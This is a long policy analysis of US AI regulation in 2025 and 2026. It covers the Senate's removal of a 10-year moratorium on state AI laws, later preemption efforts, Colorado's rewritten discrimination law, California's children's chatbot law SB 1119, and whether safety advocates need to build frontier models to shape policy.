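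By 30 May, Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). On 5 June its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. He argued that AI could change the world within two years, and that a ban without a federal plan would leave nobody able to respond. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard instead.

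Anthropic objected to preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement, but not to preemption in principle. It also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that supported a pause on state regulation and later fought state audit laws. Senators therefore heard opposing views from Anthropic and its trade association.

### The failed compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was an early critic of the moratorium. With strong support from Nashville's country music industry, her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to copy artists' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. She agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*,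 which cited Politico.

The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against AI voice cloning is meant to burden the systems that clone voices, so a company could argue in court that the exemption didn't apply. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis that night warning that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day.

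Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, and Cruz voted to strike his own provision.

The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a reconstruction for The Verge, that the moratorium seemed to have enough votes on the morning of 30 June. Blackburn, Rand Paul, Josh Hawley and all the Democrats made up 50 votes for removal. A tie would have left the provision in place unless the vice-president voted for removal. Once Susan Collins of Maine joined them, the moratorium had probably lost, and the other Republicans had little reason to defend it. The outcome therefore depended on about four Republicans, although Obsolete reported that two others had expressed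 concerns and might have replaced one of the four.

### Who moved the senators

Republicans faced pressure from state officials in their own party. According to Inside Privacy, 40 state attorneys general (Nguyen counts 37), 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the governors, had been Trump's press secretary, so it was hard to portray her as an enemy of his agenda.

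Child-safety groups and bereaved parents gave lawmakers concrete examples of harm. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products without accountability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's reasons for opposing the moratorium closely match those of the parents and the music industry. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she said the provision could let "Big Tech" continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor, she praised states for protecting children and entertainers while Congress had failed to act.

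Conservative populists also claimed credit for the victory. The podcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis spent 30 June urging listeners to contact their senators. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. He also asked Trump's advisers to keep the president out of the dispute. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never endorsed it publicly, so wavering Republicans had no excuse to support it.

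Nguyen reported that Republican staff and lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis all the credit, but Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her to abandon the deal. The populists' campaign may better explain why the rest of the party gave up so quickly. Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that hostility to Big Tech among Republicans was "the differentiating factor" (*How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025).

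AI safety groups did much of the practical work. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, and suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. Axios (2025) adds that advocates had earlier drawn attention to the risk to states' broadband money. But these groups won by showing Blackburn that the proposed text threatened children and musicians. Transformer bet that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would have passed. Blackburn's compromise supports this, since she was willing to suspend such laws for five years as long as she thought the laws she cared about were safe.

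### Whether Anthropic's dissent mattered

Blackburn said around the time of the House vote in May that there should be no moratorium until Congress had passed a federal law to replace the state ones. About two weeks later, Amodei made much the same argument in an article. The article can't have caused her initial opposition, and it didn't stop her from making a deal with Cruz at the end of June.

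Senators did not mention Anthropic when they explained the result. Cantwell's office published statements from opponents of the compromise in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The opponents quoted included a dockworkers' union, a church ministry and a road-safety group, but no AI developer. Cantwell was trying to show how broad the opposition was, and a leading AI company would have helped her do that. Perhaps Anthropic hadn't commented on the revised text, which was only a day old. Cruz blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and various left-wing groups for the defeat, but no company.

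Anthropic's position did not impress Bannon either. After the vote, he named Amodei, along with Altman and Musk, among the people he did not trust to direct AI.

The best evidence that Anthropic had some influence comes from its opponents. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" in October. However, Sacks was talking about state regulation in general, and it suited him to present it as one company's scheme. Anthropic's private lobbying may still have reassured a few senators that AI companies could live with state laws. Collins's reasons for joining the amendment would be especially useful to know, but there is no public account of them.

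Albergotti predicted in May that the company's lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, because the proposal already faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts. Little in the record contradicts this. One frontier developer supported the advocates while most of the industry opposed them, and the allies who visibly helped were Republican officials, parents and conservative activists.

### From the defence bill to the executive order

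Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported on 20 November that Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading an effort to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Much of the same coalition, including Bannon, Hawley, Newsom and Sanders, opposed the effort, and it did not produce a law.

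On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to sue a state and persuade a judge that its law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and California enacted their audit laws the following year. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor a related proposal from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had led to a ruling overriding a state AI law.

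Political pressure worked better in a Republican state. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, which suggests that Republican voters in his district did not punish him for defying the White House.

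### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years but required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Supporters of preemption were offering much more than in 2025 for a shorter and narrower override. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

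Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as covering developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

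The bill did not override state laws that protect minors or state rules for companies that use AI. Child-safety campaigners therefore had less reason to help defeat it, which made it a greater threat to AI safety groups than its narrow scope suggests. It was in effect the kind of limited override that Transformer had thought could pass in 2025.

The November midterm elections changed the bill's direction by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she was prepared to go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. At the start of December the full text was still unpublished and Congress had passed no law overriding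 state rules on frontier AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one agreement the federal government reached with the companies that year. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

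The accord depended more on the companies' consent than any other measure since 2024 did. Unlike the EU's code of practice, it had no statute behind it, so it would have imposed nothing without their signatures. OpenAI signed it three weeks after calling for mandatory national rules, so it evidently didn't think the accord ruled out a statute. Other signatories may later argue that their promises make a statute unnecessary.

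A voluntary agreement can't override state law either, so the accord leaves the Illinois audits and the California and New York disclosure rules in place. For developers already covered by those rules, the accord's main addition may be the board committee.

### Why it is easier to block than to enact

A federal bill has to pass both chambers and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so opponents need to stop it at only one of these steps. Ending a filibuster normally takes 60 votes, which means 41 senators can block an ordinary bill. Cruz therefore used the budget process, where he needed only a simple majority. This subjected the proposal to the Byrd rule and a July deadline, which gave opponents more ways to attack it.

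Opponents also didn't need to agree on a policy. Blackburn wanted a federal law on children's online safety first, the dockworkers' union was worried about jobs, and Anthropic wanted national transparency rules. Some Republicans thought states should govern themselves. All of them could support an amendment that deleted a provision. If the amendment had proposed safety audits instead, the coalition would probably have split over who should conduct them and which companies to cover.

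The same vote thresholds hurt advocates when they want Congress to act. In 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that left stricter state laws in force. Companies opposed to such a bill would need to persuade only 41 senators or the president to block it.

Opponents of preemption also have to keep winning. Its supporters lost in July 2025 and tried again in November with the defence bill. One lawmaker behind the moratorium later said they had never expected it even to leave committee, according to Briefly's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says*. The lawmaker had an obvious reason to play down the defeat, but if the claim is true, the vote set preemption back less than its margin suggests.

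Sceptics can reply that blocking the moratorium won advocates nothing new. It protected the states' power to regulate AI but gave advocates no control over how states used that power. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that remained in force and nearly 1,000 more bills waiting, but advocates still had to get those bills past legislatures and governors. The industry had its greatest influence on SB 53 and the RAISE Act after the Senate vote.

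Even that protection may have mattered less for frontier AI than for other subjects. California and New York could probably have refused the new broadband money and passed their laws, unless Cantwell was right that the commerce secretary could force them to take it. Poorer and more rural states, whose laws mostly concerned deepfakes, children and consumer protection, would have found the money harder to refuse.

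The attempt may also have helped advocates in New York by provoking a backlash. A consultant to groups opposing the moratorium told Obsolete that the attempt had made it harder for national Democrats to speak against any AI regulation. Nancy Pelosi had publicly opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's senators would press Hochul to veto their bill. As of Obsolete's June 2025 report, neither senator had taken a public position on the bill.

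## Laws on discrimination and children's chatbots: Colorado and California

Many state AI laws deal with everyday harms, such as unfair hiring software or chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves. Unions, consumer advocates and child-safety organisations have campaigned on these issues, and AI companies have taken different positions on them than on frontier safety bills. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then replaced it with a weaker one before it took effect. In California, OpenAI accepted independent audits of children's chatbots after the advocacy group Common Sense Media threatened to put stricter rules to voters. OpenAI's later endorsement of a chatbot law therefore resulted at least partly from outside pressure.

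### Colorado's law before it took effect

Algorithmic discrimination happens when an automated system treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions, for example, might keep rejecting women if the company used to reject them. Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people. It applied to the developers that make such systems and the deployers that use them.

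The law imposed a duty of care to prevent discrimination. It also required risk management programmes, impact assessments and notices to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law's chief sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, promised in a joint letter to revisit the law and address some of the concerns, and said they were willing to delay enforcement, IAPP reported.

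Technology companies warned that the law would stifle innovation, but legislators failed to agree on any changes in their 2025 session (KUNC, 2025). They tried again in a special session that August. Consumer groups, unions and the technology industry took part in five days of negotiations, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Rodriguez offered a three-month delay and also offered to drop a proposed rule requiring deployers to tell a rejected person which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced the decision.

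The two sides seemed close to a deal by the evening of Sunday 24 August. It collapsed the next morning, mainly over a joint liability clause described in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Under joint liability, a victim can usually collect all the damages from either company. If a court awarded $100,000, a developer found only 20% at fault might still have to pay the full amount.

Rodriguez said business, consumer groups, unions and educators had all agreed, but "big tech didn't like the deal because they don't like the liability", according to Denver7. The Business Software Alliance said the proposal "fell short". Legislators instead delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

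That autumn Polis convened a working group that included AI developers, companies that use AI, and consumers. His office said the group unanimously supported a new framework, and the legislature adopted it largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Polis signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the original law never took effect.

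The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Deployers must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain any adverse outcome within 30 days. The person can then ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $20,000 per violation, but private citizens can't sue under the law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

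Developers also did well on liability, the issue that had broken the earlier deal. In discrimination cases, courts will divide liability according to each company's share of the fault, so the developer in the example would owe $20,000. Developers generally won't be liable if a customer uses a system in a way the developer didn't intend. The law exempts general-purpose language models if their terms of use forbid using them for these decisions and companies don't configure or market them for that purpose.

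In Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers approve rewrite of landmark AI law addressing algorithmic discrimination*, Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, called the new law a good first step. He still wanted companies to test systems for discrimination before using them. The 2024 law came closer to that because it required companies to look for problems before anyone was harmed.

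### Why the Colorado law did not last

The collapse in August 2025 is the best evidence that a lack of industry consent hurt the law. By his own account, Rodriguez had an agreement that satisfied everyone except the technology companies, and he dropped it when they objected. He told the Senate that he couldn't find "a path forward that works for everyone", the Kiowa County Press reported. He may also have doubted that Polis would sign a bill the companies disliked. The developers in the working group supported the version that finally passed.

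But the 2024 law had also lacked Governor Polis's full support. Newsom and Hochul made sure that frontier safety bills suited them before signing, whereas Polis signed before resolving his objections. He then had nearly two years to get the law rewritten, because its requirements had not yet taken effect.

The law also affected far more businesses than SB 53, which imposes its full duties on about five companies. Any Colorado employer or lender that used a high-risk system might have had to assess it. Jennifer Bacon, a Democratic leader in the state House, said companies worried about being responsible for harm from technology they hadn't made. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) shows that local businesses welcomed the delay too. A frontier developer's endorsement would have done little to address their complaints.

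Some other explanations fit the timing less well. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions President Trump's efforts to override state laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. The EU bodies agreed to the delay in May 2026, long after Polis had convened his working group. Federal pressure came earlier and may have mattered more, although Polis had wanted changes since before Trump returned to office.

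xAI sued to block the 2024 law. On 27 April 2026 a federal court ordered a pause in enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Weiser had asked for the order jointly with xAI, so it was not a ruling that the law was invalid. The lawsuit gave legislators another reason to act quickly, but it can't explain why they had been trying to revise the law since 2024. The order also covered any replacement, and xAI had signalled that it would keep fighting. In July the new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027.

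Colorado's experience is consistent with Yandle's theory that lasting regulation needs support from companies that benefit from it. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because a law with a reluctant governor, wide coverage and a distant start date would have been vulnerable anyway.

### Two chatbot bills in October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Governor Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another. Companion chatbots are AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. California's definition includes general-purpose products such as ChatGPT if they can meet a user's social needs.

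Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

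AB 1064, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have gone further than SB 243 by prohibiting companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit conversations. SB 243 allows a company to offer such a chatbot if it takes the required precautions.

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, while the industry fought it. Bauer-Kahan told Tech Policy Press that she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. Companies had more success shaping SB 243. Early versions required third-party audits, and TechNet says legislators removed that requirement after hearing from the industry about costs and trade secrets. Some advocates withdrew their support after legislators amended the bill.

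Newsom wrote that AB 1064 could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children using these products. He promised to work with legislators in 2026 on a new bill that built on SB 243, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On frontier safety, he had similarly vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later, but this time Common Sense didn't wait for him to act.

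### The rival ballot measures

Californians can put their own proposed laws and constitutional amendments to a public vote, which bypasses the legislature and the governor's veto. Soon after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense proposed a ballot measure with similar restrictions. OpenAI responded in December with its own measure, which largely repeated SB 243. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both. Critics called this manipulative, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

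In January 2026 the two organisations replaced their proposals with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on children using chatbots capable of erotic conversation and on smartphones in schools. OpenAI accepted independent audits, with child-safety risks reported to the attorney general, and new limits on advertising and the use of children's data. The table compares the joint measure with SB 243 and with SB 1119, the law California eventually enacted.

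| Subject | SB 243 (2025) | Joint ballot measure (January 2026) | SB 1119 as enacted (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra protection for users the company knows are children | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child |
| Independent audits | None | Required | Required |
| Advertising | No specific limits | No advertising targeted at children | No targeting with a child's data |
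| Emotional manipulation | Reminders that the chatbot is an AI | No simulated romance with children or encouragement of isolation | Reasonable measures against romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and encouragement of isolation |

The joint measure needed 546,651 signatures and had to qualify by 25 June to appear on the November ballot. Padilla called it a significant breakthrough but wanted legislators to handle the matter. The measure would have amended the state constitution, which California's legislature can't change without going back to voters.

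On 18 March a coalition of other child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups published an open letter against the measure, titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. Common Sense and OpenAI paused the campaign, and the dispute moved back to the legislature.

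### From the ballot measure to SB 1119

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assembly Member Buffy Wicks based SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023, on the ballot measure's framework. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39–0. By July its supporters included Common Sense, Children Now and Encode, although the last two wanted it strengthened. No frontier developer appeared on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters or opponents.

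Trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but they preferred it to a ballot measure. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction" and praised legislators for keeping the issue where all sides could negotiate. The ballot campaign therefore made a legislative compromise more attractive, even to companies that disliked this bill.

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the talks. A participant described moments of "intense negotiation" but wouldn't say which points caused them. Forlini writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. That seems slightly too strong, because even companies that ban children must check users' ages and publish a description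 of how they do it, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

In the last week of August, OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which summarises a Politico report, doesn't specify what he wanted changed. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week. Legislators amended the bill on Friday 28 August, and one of the changes narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same day. The legislature passed the bill the following Monday, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

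The timing suggests that OpenAI was waiting for the final text, and perhaps that its support depended on the amendments. It doesn't prove that Altman obtained them. Limits on lawsuits would help every chatbot company, and trade groups had been complaining about the bill's liability rules since at least July.

The rules on memory also changed. The July version of the bill required chatbots to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent allowed more memory. The final law still turns memory off by default but has separate provisions for users aged 16 and over. In its letter, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to its product for teenagers and praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of it. TechNet had also objected to the July rule, so several companies may have asked for the change.

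The industry group TechNet asked legislators to remove the audits and the default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, but both stayed in the law. SB 1119 does address TechNet's complaint about overlap with SB 243, because it replaces the older law's rules for children.

OpenAI's endorsement probably wasn't needed for the bill to pass or for Newsom to sign it. The Senate had voted unanimously months earlier, and Newsom had publicly promised a law of this kind. He also faced pressure from families. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. His mother, Maria, spoke at the signing news conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

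### Whether the ballot threat produced the endorsement

A company has a reason to compromise when it might lose a public vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Common Sense's original measure would have cost OpenAI $100 million and had a 40% chance of passing despite a $20 million campaign by OpenAI against it. Fighting would then have cost OpenAI $60 million on average (40% of $100 million, plus $20 million), so it should have preferred any compromise that cost less. If the measure had only a 10% chance of passing, the average would have been $30 million, and Common Sense could have demanded less.

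The example also explains why OpenAI proposed a rival measure, which made the stricter one less likely to take effect and so reduced what OpenAI had to concede. OpenAI could also threaten an expensive campaign. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that exempted them from a state employment law. Common Sense's decision to drop its chatbot ban suggests that it took seriously the risk of losing.

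OpenAI's December proposal is good evidence of the rules it preferred when writing alone. The proposal mostly repeated existing law, but a month later the company accepted audits and new limits on advertising. The threat of a vote is the most obvious reason for the quick change.

Other pressures may have contributed. The Raine family had already sued OpenAI, and 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies on 9 December, demanding safeguards that included independent audits. OpenAI had also announced parental controls in September 2025, which made similar legal requirements easier to accept. These pressures don't explain why OpenAI agreed to a joint measure with the group it had been trying to defeat, but they make the change less surprising.

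The threat explains OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119 less directly. By 28 August 2026 the deadline for the November ballot had passed, so OpenAI no longer faced a vote that year. But it had publicly supported audits, age checks and limits on advertising in January, and would have had trouble opposing a bill with the same main elements. Its letter presented SB 1119 as a continuation of the joint measure. The letter also promoted ChatGPT for Teens, launched ten days earlier with many of the required protections, so by then the company could also benefit from publicity around the law.

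### Whether the joint measure gave away too much

The critics object that Common Sense used its threat to get an agreement with OpenAI when advocates could have won more without one. Later events partly support them. After the ballot campaign stopped, the Senate unanimously passed SB 1119, a bill with audits, time limits and a right for families to sue. Children Now, which had condemned the ballot measure's enforcement rules, supported the bill. A constitutional amendment would also have made any weaknesses hard to correct, whereas legislators can amend SB 1119 with an ordinary bill.

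But the legislators built on the framework that OpenAI had already accepted in the January agreement, so the company couldn't easily claim that the framework's main requirements were unworkable. This helped the critics improve on that agreement. If Common Sense had never threatened a vote, OpenAI might have argued for little more than SB 243, as it had in December.

Advocates never got the ban they had sought in AB 1064. SB 1119 lets companies offer children a chatbot that could produce harmful content if they take reasonable measures to prevent it. Common Sense gave up a similar ban in its deal with OpenAI, but Newsom had already vetoed the idea in October 2025 and might well have done so again. Only a ballot measure could have avoided his veto, and Common Sense would have had to fight OpenAI's campaign and risk losing.

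## What leverage outsiders have without building models

Common Sense Media won audits from OpenAI by threatening a ballot measure, which any group with enough money and signatures can do. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes still believe they must build frontier models to shape policy. Anthropic is the main test of that belief. Its support has made some laws easier to defend, but outsiders proposed several of those laws. In 2026, outsiders also raised election money on the same scale as the industry. But a large share of the money behind their biggest political group came from Anthropic, so some outsiders are less independent of developers than they appear.

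### The argument for building

Companies that train frontier models can tell legislators that a rule is workable because they already follow something similar, but outside advocates have no such experience to cite. When Anthropic proposed a transparency law, for example, it said the safety framework that companies would have to publish was "akin to" its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

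Developers also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic claims "a front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that a frontier developer is one of the few organisations that can credibly report a near miss, such as a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. The developer can see how people use its models and has some commercial reason not to raise false alarms. He expects this knowledge to matter more if companies keep their strongest models for internal use.

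A friendly developer can also break the industry's unity. Leicht writes that Anthropic provides "industry cover" for laws that opponents would otherwise dismiss as attempts to slow AI down. Policymakers privately reason that a bill can't be too extreme if Anthropic accepts it. Anthropic's support is useful because the company's position is usually between those of the safety groups and the rest of the industry. A governor would learn very little from its support if it endorsed every bill that safety groups proposed.

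Defenders of this strategy also hope that if one company can be careful and still compete, its rivals will find it harder to claim that safety rules would ruin them.

Leicht, who admires much of what Anthropic does, thinks these advantages undermine one another. Once a company campaigns for a law, opponents can treat its warnings about AI as lobbying. If it moves too far from its competitors, its endorsement no longer reassures anyone about the rest of the industry. After David Sacks attacked Anthropic over state regulation, Dario Amodei said in a statement that the company and the administration wanted the same thing, 404 Media reported. Breaking with the industry can therefore bring political attacks, and a company that depends on government goodwill may not always be willing to risk them.

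Leicht also doubts that Anthropic's support was decisive for SB 53, whose success he calls "somewhat politically overdetermined". He expects future AI laws to pass because one side wins a political fight, with less need for a company in the middle.

### The argument against building

Critics reply that outsiders already supply the proposals, and that developers use their place in the negotiations mainly to weaken those proposals. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost important provisions before they were final. The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 before endorsing it. The records don't show which changes the company wanted, only that it worked on the bill for some time before speaking about it publicly.

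A developer's support may also limit a law to what the developer already does. Anthropic compared its proposal with its own policy, and the comparison supports this criticism as well as the company's case. Transformer described SB 53 as requiring a few powerful companies to publish documents "that most already share publicly, albeit inconsistently". The concessions didn't satisfy the bill's opponents, and Nathan Calvin of Encode said that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy".

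The criticism fits Anthropic's recent proposals less well. Anthropic (2026) called transparency alone "insufficient" and argued that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. None of the state laws passed since 2024 gives officials that power. But a company risks little by proposing a strict rule that no legislature is close to adopting, so its behaviour in a real negotiation, such as the one in Massachusetts, is better evidence.

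Other critics object to the whole strategy. Staying at the frontier is enormously expensive, and the investors and computing companies that fund it expect a return. These critics argue that even a developer with sincere founders will come to resist costly rules or reshape them to suit itself. They also argue that its entry adds another competitor to the race it wanted to restrain.

Academic work on industry influence gives the critics some support. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture (an industry bending regulation to its own interests) in the United States. The researchers asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies and groups were influencing policy, and how. The table shows the channels the experts named most often.

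| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy directed at legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as steering research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and supplying their default standards. State laws built around the safety frameworks that developers invented may be an example. The experts worried about weak or absent regulation, but also about regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. A developer could therefore have captured a law that it openly supported.

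The study counted how many experts raised each channel, not how often that channel changed a law. Wei and colleagues published it in October 2024, before any of the state laws on frontier safety had passed, so it is better evidence of what experts feared than of what happened afterward.

Some proposed remedies would give outsiders some of the advantages of building models. These include more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and better access to policymakers for civil society. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and recommends binding rules for dealings between officials and companies. It also suggests coalitions, lawsuits and public pressure on regulators, none of which requires building a model.

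### What outsiders can do when an executive decides

Groups that draft and sponsor a bill decide what legislators argue about first. They lose much of that control once a governor's staff start to negotiate, as the sponsors of the RAISE Act discovered. Their main remaining advantage is that they can keep trying. Senator Andrew Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he accepted the final deal but was "not satisfied that this is the end of the conversation", and that the sponsors would try again to fix the reporting rule. A provision that one state drops can also return in another, as mandatory audits did in Illinois.

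Expert advice is most useful when a governor has asked for it, as Newsom did before SB 53, though he can still ignore the parts he dislikes. Outside experts depend on developers for much of their evidence because they usually can't see a company's internal tests. Disclosure rules and independent evaluations would reduce that dependence, so a modest law requiring them can strengthen outsiders' position in the next dispute.

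Public opinion gives a governor a reason to sign a bill, but it seldom determines the details. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. A governor could satisfy many of those people with a weak law, since few would know which clauses had been removed. Dean Ball told Transformer he doubted that the average American would trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk". Public support also competes with a politician's need for donations. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said of Newsom's choice on SB 53, "He needs money from the tech industry. That's really the equation."

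Voters may have begun to care more about AI by November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, and 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community. Many were probably thinking about electricity bills and water use. The poll is good evidence that siding with the AI industry has become risky for politicians, but it doesn't show that voters would punish a governor for removing audits.

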